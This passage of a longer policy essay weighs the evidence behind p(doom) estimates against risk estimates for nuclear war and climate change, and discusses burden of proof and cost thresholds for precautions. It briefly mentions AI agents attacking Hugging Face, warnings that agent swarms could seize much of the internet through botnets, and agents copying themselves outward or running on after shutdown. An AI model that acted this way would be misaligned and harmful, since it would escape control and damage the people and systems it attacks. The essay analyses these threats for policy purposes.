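The language models agree with each other much more closely than the researchers do, but this agreement is the least informative result. If the 241 answers were independent measurements, their average would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. But the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk also says the answers are unlikely to be independent. Adding a hundred more models trained on the same text would make the average look more precise without making it more accurate. AIRO's forecasters may have the same problem, since they are also AI systems.

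The disagreement in the 2022 tournament is more revealing because both groups answered the same question. They had months to hear each other's reasons, yet their final medians still differed by a factor of eight, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments can't be the whole explanation. A follow-up study traced much of the gap to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. The evidence available in 2022 wasn't strong enough to move thoughtful people away from their initial views, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

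Hanania concludes that a non-expert can learn little from experts who can't agree on anything, which goes a bit too far. An outsider who thinks the two tournament groups are equally likely to be right can average the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% to get about 1.7%. If she trusts the superforecasters nine times as much, which their better general record might justify, she still gets 0.6%, because the higher figure raises the mean noticeably even when it has little weight. To reach one in a million, she would have to be almost sure that both groups' estimates were far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor think that possible, because both groups could share the same biases, but they offer no evidence strong enough to make anyone almost sure of it.

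How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on the decision. One of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, a serious effort to reduce the risk. But a 10% chance would obviously call for a different policy than a one-in-a-million chance, and someone who thinks the survey respondents are guessing can't use the surveys to rule out the lower figure.

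AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses could eventually provide some of the missing track record. Harford points out that we can observe whether AI has killed a thousand people or destroyed a billion pounds. If the programs assign such losses very low probabilities and the losses keep happening, nobody should rely on the same programs' figure for a billion deaths. A good record on small losses would be weaker evidence for that figure than a bad record would be against it, because the worst disasters may require a system very different from those that caused the small ones.

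## Comparing the burden of evidence with nuclear war and climate change

People who distrust all p(doom) estimates often contrast AI with dangers that scientists have studied for decades, especially nuclear war and climate change. The burden of evidence is how much evidence a claim needs before people should believe it or act on it, and who has to supply it. Critics may be demanding more evidence for AI risk than for the older threats. To check, we need to look at how people estimate the chance of nuclear war or ruinous warming.

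### Estimating the chance of a nuclear war

Physicists know what nuclear weapons do. The United States dropped two on cities in 1945, and governments have since set off more than 2,000 in tests. But no test can measure how likely anyone is to start a nuclear war.

In 2008, Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, published what he believed was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He explained it for students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. To keep the analysis manageable, he considered only one trigger, a crisis over Cuba, and split the path to war into four steps.

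| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgement |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | Judgement |

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Over a 78-year lifetime, that is between 1.5% and about one in three. Hellman calls the estimate a lower bound because a nuclear war could also start over Berlin, Georgia or Kashmir.

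Like Carlsmith's calculation, Hellman's covers only one route and depends on judgement for the steps that have never happened. Even the two historical figures are rough. With three events in fifty years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 18% a year, and we can learn almost nothing about the proportion of such events that lead to a crisis from one crisis in three events. Hellman also had to decide which events to count. He included an American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe, which never led to a crisis like the Cuban one.

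For the third step, Hellman relied on the people who had managed the 1962 missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%. Hellman gave Bundy's figure little weight because Kennedy's advisers hadn't known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and had barely considered that Soviet troops on the island might have battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to go above 1%, but it doesn't show how far. With Bundy's figure, the bottom of Hellman's range would fall tenfold, to 0.002% a year.

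### Near misses as evidence

Hellman's later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss that has always come up tails, meaning no war. An observer learns little from the run of tails alone, but learns more by seeing that the coin teetered on its edge before falling, as it did in 1962 during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. None had crashed before July 2000, but its tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal accident that month, a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, a fire broke out and the aircraft crashed. An analyst could have seen the danger from earlier cases of the first two steps, before any aircraft had gone through all four.

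The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is similar evidence about AI, because the agents completed some early steps of a feared chain but went no further. The comparison is weaker for the later steps, because nobody has a set of partial AI takeovers from which to estimate their probability. Engineers could have estimated the probability of the later steps for Concorde from fires on other aircraft, and Hellman suggests estimating it for nuclear war from war games and from failures of ordinary deterrence, such as the outbreak of the First World War.

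It is also hard to estimate how close a near miss came to nuclear war. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that one Soviet submarine would have fired its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out that by other accounts the captain never came close to firing. They list 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and 60 incidents that might have led to one, but decline to give a probability because it would take too much guesswork. Some experts think many of these incidents came close to war, while others think no incident since 1945 has.

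Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* recounts a 1960 incident in which an early warning system reported with "99.9% certainty" that Russian missiles were on their way. Officers eventually worked out that it had detected the rising moon. A pessimist can cite this as a case of a machine nearly starting a war, while an optimist can cite it as a case of people catching a machine's mistake. People interpret AI incidents in the same two ways.

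By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler method. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he argued that a 10% annual risk of nuclear war is almost surely too high, since the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years without one. He thought 0.1% seemed too low, because current policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a war. He therefore settled on about 1% a year, or roughly 0.3% to 3%.

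The argument against an annual risk of 10% is solid, but the argument against 0.1% is mostly intuition, although Hellman says that the vast majority of the roughly 1,000 people in his informal poll agreed with him. Sixty years without nuclear war would be 94% likely at an annual risk of 0.1% and 55% likely at 1%. That record alone therefore favours 0.1%, and only the near misses could justify 1%.

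Other estimates vary even more. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a wiki page that collects them, lists annual figures from 0.0001% to 7%, a 70,000-fold range. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes a survey, published by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005, that asked for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 respondents gave answers from 0% to 100%, and only 18 gave answers in the most common band, 1% to 9%. The ten years passed without an attack. Scouras concludes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the same about p(doom).

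### Measured warming and the unmeasured end of the chain

Climate scientists have much better data. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reported in 2021 that the decade from 2011 to 2020 was about 1.1°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, and that people had caused essentially all of that warming.

The physics has also passed tests that it could have failed. John Tyndall showed in his laboratory in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere. Balloon and satellite measurements later confirmed both effects, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both layers. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed.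 Ten matched it, and 14 did after adjusting for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

The main uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. It considers 2.5°C to 4°C likely and 2°C to 5°C very likely, which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 90%. If S is the sensitivity and C the concentration of carbon dioxide, which was about 280 parts per million before industry, then

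eventual warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

At today's level of roughly 425 parts per million, carbon dioxide alone would eventually cause 1.2°C of warming if S, the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide, is 2°C. It would cause 1.8°C if S is 3°C and 3.0°C if S is 5°C. Forecasters of AI risk have no equation like this, with one main unknown and a measured range for it.

The IPCC has high confidence in the range's lower limit of 2°C but only medium confidence in its upper limit of 5°C, because it can't rule out higher values. This is partly because it's uncertain how clouds will respond. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman argued in 2015 that the small chance of extreme warming should dominate climate policy. They put the chance of eventually exceeding 6°C at about 10% on the path they expected emissions to follow. The IPCC has since narrowed its range, which makes 6°C less likely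 for any given level of carbon dioxide, but still possible.

Estimates of what extreme warming would do to societies depend much more on opinion. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues interviewed eleven leading researchers on climate and armed conflict. The researchers' best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%, and they put the chance of a substantial further increase in conflict risk at 26% in a world 4°C warmer. These are expert judgements like those in the AI surveys, although the climate experts had many past wars to study. No tested model covers the step from more wars to a collapse that humanity never recovers from.

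| | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Two bombed cities; no nuclear exchange between two armed states; disputed near misses | About 1.1°C of measured warming; no global collapse | Incidents with limited damage; people regained control each time |
| Tested mechanism | Blast and fallout, yes; nuclear winter only in models | The greenhouse effect, yes; social collapse, no | Unintended aims and unauthorised access observed; lasting takeover untested |
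| Quantitative model | Hellman's chain for one trigger, half of it judgement | Sensitivity of 2°C to 5°C; nothing comparable for collapse | Chains such as Carlsmith's, with every probability a judgement |

Critics who demand a validated probability before governments act on AI are asking for something that doesn't exist for nuclear war either. They have a stronger case if they demand a tested account of the harm. It is well established that existing warheads could kill enormous numbers of people and that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but people dispute whether an AI capable of defeating humanity will ever exist.

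### Extraordinary claims

In September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objected that talk of extinction makes almost any sacrifice seem tolerable, however unlikely extinction is. It argues that analysts should separately examine what systems have demonstrably done, how likely an outcome is, and how bad it would be.

The slogan in the title has a precise meaning in probability theory. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of one in 1,000, and we then find evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises only to 9%. To reach even odds, the evidence would have to be about 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true. If the claim started at 5%, evidence 19 times as likely would be enough. Calling a claim extraordinary therefore assumes that its starting probability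 is very low, and part of the disagreement about AI risk is whether that assumption is right.

The article's example is a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He wrote on 12 September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. People can check such a claim against current evidence and, by late 2027, against what happened. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper summarising a Guardian article, Gary Marcus accepted that individual weakly defended sites might be attacked but thought it absurd to call the whole internet vulnerable. He could point to a British government evaluation in which Anthropic's Mythos model, acting on its own, broke into only small, weakly defended systems.

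The same summary quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the AI industry. She says that claims of extinction by superintelligence are unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them. Her objection, like Andreessen's, applies mainly to the end of the chain. Researchers can't test full-scale nuclear war either, but they still study the steps that could lead to one.

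Some people who want better evidence accept that AI is dangerous. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom, asks for the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind the numbers. It also says that AI brings real risks that developers and governments must account for. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a story isn't evidence merely because each event seems to follow from the one before. It sets a fairly modest standard for evidence, under which results must withstand wide scrutiny and replication but don't always need peer review before publication.

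### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

Homeland Security News Wire cites a calculation that physicists made in 1942 as its model of good practice. That July, Robert Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley to consider whether an atomic bomb was possible. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse the nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

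Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures and found assumptions that he couldn't justify. According to *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender*, a Spanish-language column in Diario Las Américas, Robert Serber recalled that the question took only a few hours. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that fusion would add with the energy the air would lose by radiation, and found that the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was smallest, at about 1.6 to 1, at temperatures far above what the bombs then planned could produce. They also made what they called extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts.

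The calculation showed that the particular reaction Teller feared could not sustain itself, provided the physics was right. The report left open the possibility of some more complicated form of burning and recommended further work. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another physicist, Gregory Breit, to redo the calculation from first principles, and Breit reached the same answer.

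Bethe's conclusion about the atmosphere survived, but the same weapons programme got a different calculation wrong, and the error did real harm. In March 1954 the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died months later.

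Both articles use this history against people who make alarming claims about AI. But Teller only had to raise the possibility that the air would burn, and the people building the bomb then had to show that it wouldn't before they tested one. By this precedent, the developers of a dangerous technology carry the burden of evidence, at least when somebody describes a specific way it could destroy everything.

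Diario Las Américas notes that work on the bomb continued while physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and that nobody asked for a law or an agreement between rival laboratories. That is true, but one government controlled the project and could have stopped the test by itself, whereas AI developers are competing private companies. The 1942 arrangement also had a fault that should not be repeated, because the physicists checked their own project in secret and the public had no say in the risk.

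The 1942 precedent helps least with the question critics most want answered, which is whether people will keep control of a system more capable than themselves. Teller's fear concerned one reaction, and the physicists could assess it by comparing two quantities. No such comparison would answer the question about control. The precedent is useful when a calculation can settle the matter, but not when a decision has to be made before anybody can do the calculation.

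### Reasons that citizens can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against p(doom) on political as well as statistical grounds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Forecasters may believe what they like, and companies may use forecasts in their own decisions, but a government that acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, and the forecaster has to supply the explanation.

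They say this matters most when a policy is costly and the costs fall unevenly. Their example is a ban on openly released AI models, which anybody can download and modify. A small company that depends on such a model would bear much of the cost, and its owner doesn't have to accept some experts' estimate of a 10% risk as a reason for the ban.

The principle works well against policies supported only by a guessed probability, but it doesn't rule out all action on uncertain threats. Reasonable people can reject every published probability of nuclear war, but few deny that a war is possible and would be terrible. Governments can cite those facts to justify restrictions on plutonium. They could similarly justify rules on AI cyberattacks by citing what AI agents have already done to real companies.

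The principle also has to protect people who bear risks that others create. Suppose a developer releases a system that some experts think might kill everyone. A member of the public could say that she never agreed to the risk and can reasonably reject the developer's assurance that it is small. Allowing the release therefore also imposes a controversial belief on other people, namely that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that states have always needed stronger reasons to forbid something than to allow it. That is a fair account of ordinary liberal practice, but it developed for harms that courts could punish or compensate afterwards, which would be impossible after human extinction.

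### The danger of waiting for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to focus on harms that are easy to count and systematically neglect those that are new, spread out or still to come. It cites the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay regulation. The paper recommends designing the earliest rules to produce evidence, and lists 15 goals for them, including requiring developers to report incidents, document their systems and give outsiders access.

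California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy contains a similar argument. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice after he vetoed a stricter AI bill. They wrote that policy can draw on simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as past harms, and that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. The argument is stronger for bombs than for AI, because by 1945 physicists had a theory that predicted the explosion. Later that year, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend.

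These histories are somewhat one-sided. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous because the warnings about them were right. Governments have also acted on evidence that later research weakened. In 1977 Congress required a cancer warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin because rats that ate large amounts had developed tumours. It dropped the requirement in 2000, after researchers found that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in people. Judging whether early action is usually worthwhile requires counting cases of both kinds, which neither report does.

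The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities may leave them unprepared or make protection impossible. Its suggestions include early warning systems and safety plans that take effect when particular evidence appears, so governments can decide on a response in advance and apply it only if needed.

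### How much probability justifies a measure

Whether to believe that a catastrophe will happen and whether to act against it are separate questions, though much of the argument about waiting for proof treats them as one. People buy fire insurance, for example, without believing that their house will burn down. Evidence determines how probable a catastrophe is, but how probable it has to be before a measure is worthwhile depends on the measure's cost, how much it would help and whether people could reverse it.

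Military planners have separated the two questions before. In 1955 the US Army tried to decide how often it could tolerate an accidental nuclear explosion on American soil. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, it reasoned that such accidents should be no more frequent than natural disasters that do similar damage. Hellman, citing Schlosser's book, reports that the Army set the acceptable annual probability at one in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. Few people today would accept the second figure, but the method at least requires its users to state how much risk they consider acceptable.

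In the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, Hellman applied the same criterion to full-scale nuclear war and found that the highest acceptable probability was about 0.0005% a year. His 2008 range runs from 40 to 1,000 times that limit, so he doesn't need a precise estimate to conclude that the risk is unacceptable.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any measure. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, C the cost of the measure, and r the fraction of the risk that it removes. The measure is worth its cost if the probability p of the catastrophe satisfies

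p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a government values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $10,000 trillion, which is more than eighty years of the whole world's economic output. It is considering two invented measures:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and incident reports | $20 billion | 1% | 0.02% |
| Ten-year halt to training larger models | $20 trillion | 20% | 1% |

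Both measures are worthwhile at Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%. At the superforecasters' 0.38% from the 2022 tournament, the testing is worthwhile but the halt is not, and at Thorstad's one in five million, neither is. A person can therefore think an AI catastrophe very unlikely and still favour some precautions. To oppose the testing, a critic would have to put the risk below one in 5,000, or argue that the testing would cost more, help less or prevent a smaller loss than the table assumes.

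Whether the halt is justified depends heavily on r. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, r is negative, and no probability of catastrophe, however high, would justify the halt. Someone who shows that AI is very dangerous still has to show that their preferred measure would reduce the danger.

Reversibility affects the decision because people may learn something by waiting. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.01%. The average is about 1.5%, which is above the threshold for a halt, and starting the halt now has an expected net benefit of about $10 trillion. But if a year of testing would show which figure is right, the government could wait and start the halt only if the risk turned out to be 3%.

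Waiting a year is worth about $17 trillion if the delay loses a tenth of the halt's benefit, but only about $5 trillion if it loses half. With these numbers, the government should wait if the delay loses less than about a third of the benefit, and otherwise act at once. People who want more evidence and people who want a halt now may therefore agree on the risk but disagree about how quickly the chance to act will disappear.

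A halt that people can lift is also less harmful than a permanent one, which favours trying it. But some of its harms are irreversible too. If AI would have helped to cure a disease during those ten years, lifting the halt won't bring back the people who died of it.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Critics rightly object that counting future people in the threshold formula can make any probability above zero seem decisive. It could raise L a millionfold, which would lower the threshold for the halt from 1% to one in 100 million. Yudkowsky called an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. You don't believe him, but if the number is large enough, the expected loss is large enough to justify paying, even when you multiply by the tiny probability that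 he is telling the truth.

Some people apply this reasoning to AI. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's newsletter post, says that estimates of p(doom) give an illusion of precision, but that even if the odds are minuscule, the consequences are large enough to be worth discussing. That is a reasonable case for discussion, which takes little effort, but it would be a poor argument for a ten-year halt to AI development.

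One reply is to ignore probabilities below some limit. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a danger such a man doesn't worry about. But whether a danger falls below the limit depends on how people divide it up. If a disaster with a probability of one in 1,000 could happen in twenty ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000, people following Buffon's rule could consider each way separately and ignore them all. The result also depends on the period they consider. Hellman puts the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction at about one in 100 million a year, far below Buffon's limit, but over a million years it comes to about 1%.

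The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every rule for weighing small chances of enormous prizes has some implausible consequence. Suppose somebody keeps offering to exchange your prize for one that is vastly better but slightly less likely. Each exchange seems sensible, but if you accept them all, you end up with almost no chance of an astronomically large prize. If you refuse at some point, you are saying that a tiny drop in probability outweighs any improvement in the prize. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

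Governments can make decisions without solving this puzzle, because they can ask what evidence connects a measure with the disaster. The mugger might be lying, and he might equally well be testing you and plan to kill everyone if you pay. Without evidence for either his threat or its opposite, the two roughly cancel out. No one knows which measure would reduce the risk of an alien invasion either, so there is no value of r to put in the formula. A merely imagined disaster usually fails this test of evidence, however large its L.

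AI risk does better on this test than the mugger's threat, but only for some measures. Testing agents in sealed environments and making it harder for them to reach the internet would plausibly have helped in the incidents so far. It is much less clear that a worldwide halt would reduce the risk, because a country that ignored it might build the dangerous system anyway.

People who worry about AI also reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities, since the median estimates in the surveys run from 0.38% to 10%. This is a good answer for people who accept the surveys, but it won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't. The better reply to them is to propose measures that would be worthwhile even if the probability were much lower than the surveys suggest, or that have other benefits, such as fewer cyberattacks.

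### Who should supply the evidence

Whoever makes a claim usually has to support it, and this applies equally to the claims that AI will probably kill everyone and that AI developers will keep control of their systems. A critic who says the risk is negligible is making a forecast about machines that don't exist yet and has to defend it, while one who says only that the case for doom is unproven is claiming very little and so needs very little evidence.

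People often don't apply this rule to existing policies. Hellman complained in 2008 that defenders of nuclear deterrence rejected every proposed change as too risky, although nobody had estimated how risky deterrence itself was. AI companies and their critics can make the same mistake. Someone who opposes regulation because it might slow medical research or let China take the lead is comparing a risk she has thought about with one she hasn't tried to estimate.

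It also matters who holds the evidence. Homeland Security News Wire concedes that most people can't assess the most capable models and must trust the companies that build them, and concludes that technical experts should be careful what they claim. That dependence is an even better reason to make the companies show their evidence, because outside critics and governments without access can't supply internal test results. Even when METR got access to Anthropic's research, the company redacted much of the key evidence from METR's public report.

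Regulators assign the burden of evidence differently for different products. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A carmaker in the United States can sell a new model without government approval, and regulators then have to find any defects. Builders of nuclear reactors must satisfy a regulator first, and Hellman says they design modern plants to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. The burden tends to fall on the maker when a failure would be severe and hard to undo. By that standard, developers should have to show that a system is safe if it could spread beyond their control, while for an ordinary chatbot, critics should have to provide evidence of danger.

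No developer can prove that a system is safe in every possible way, so a law that required such proof would effectively ban AI. The same standard would have stopped the physicists from testing their bomb, since they acknowledged in their report that they hadn't ruled out every form of burning. A regulator can ask for less, such as evidence that agents can't copy themselves to outside computers or keep running after their operators shut them down.

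Critics of a developer then have to describe the danger precisely enough for someone to check it. Teller did this when he said which nuclei might react and how the fire would spread. His colleagues also had the figures needed to test his claim, whereas outsiders who warn about AI usually lack such figures.
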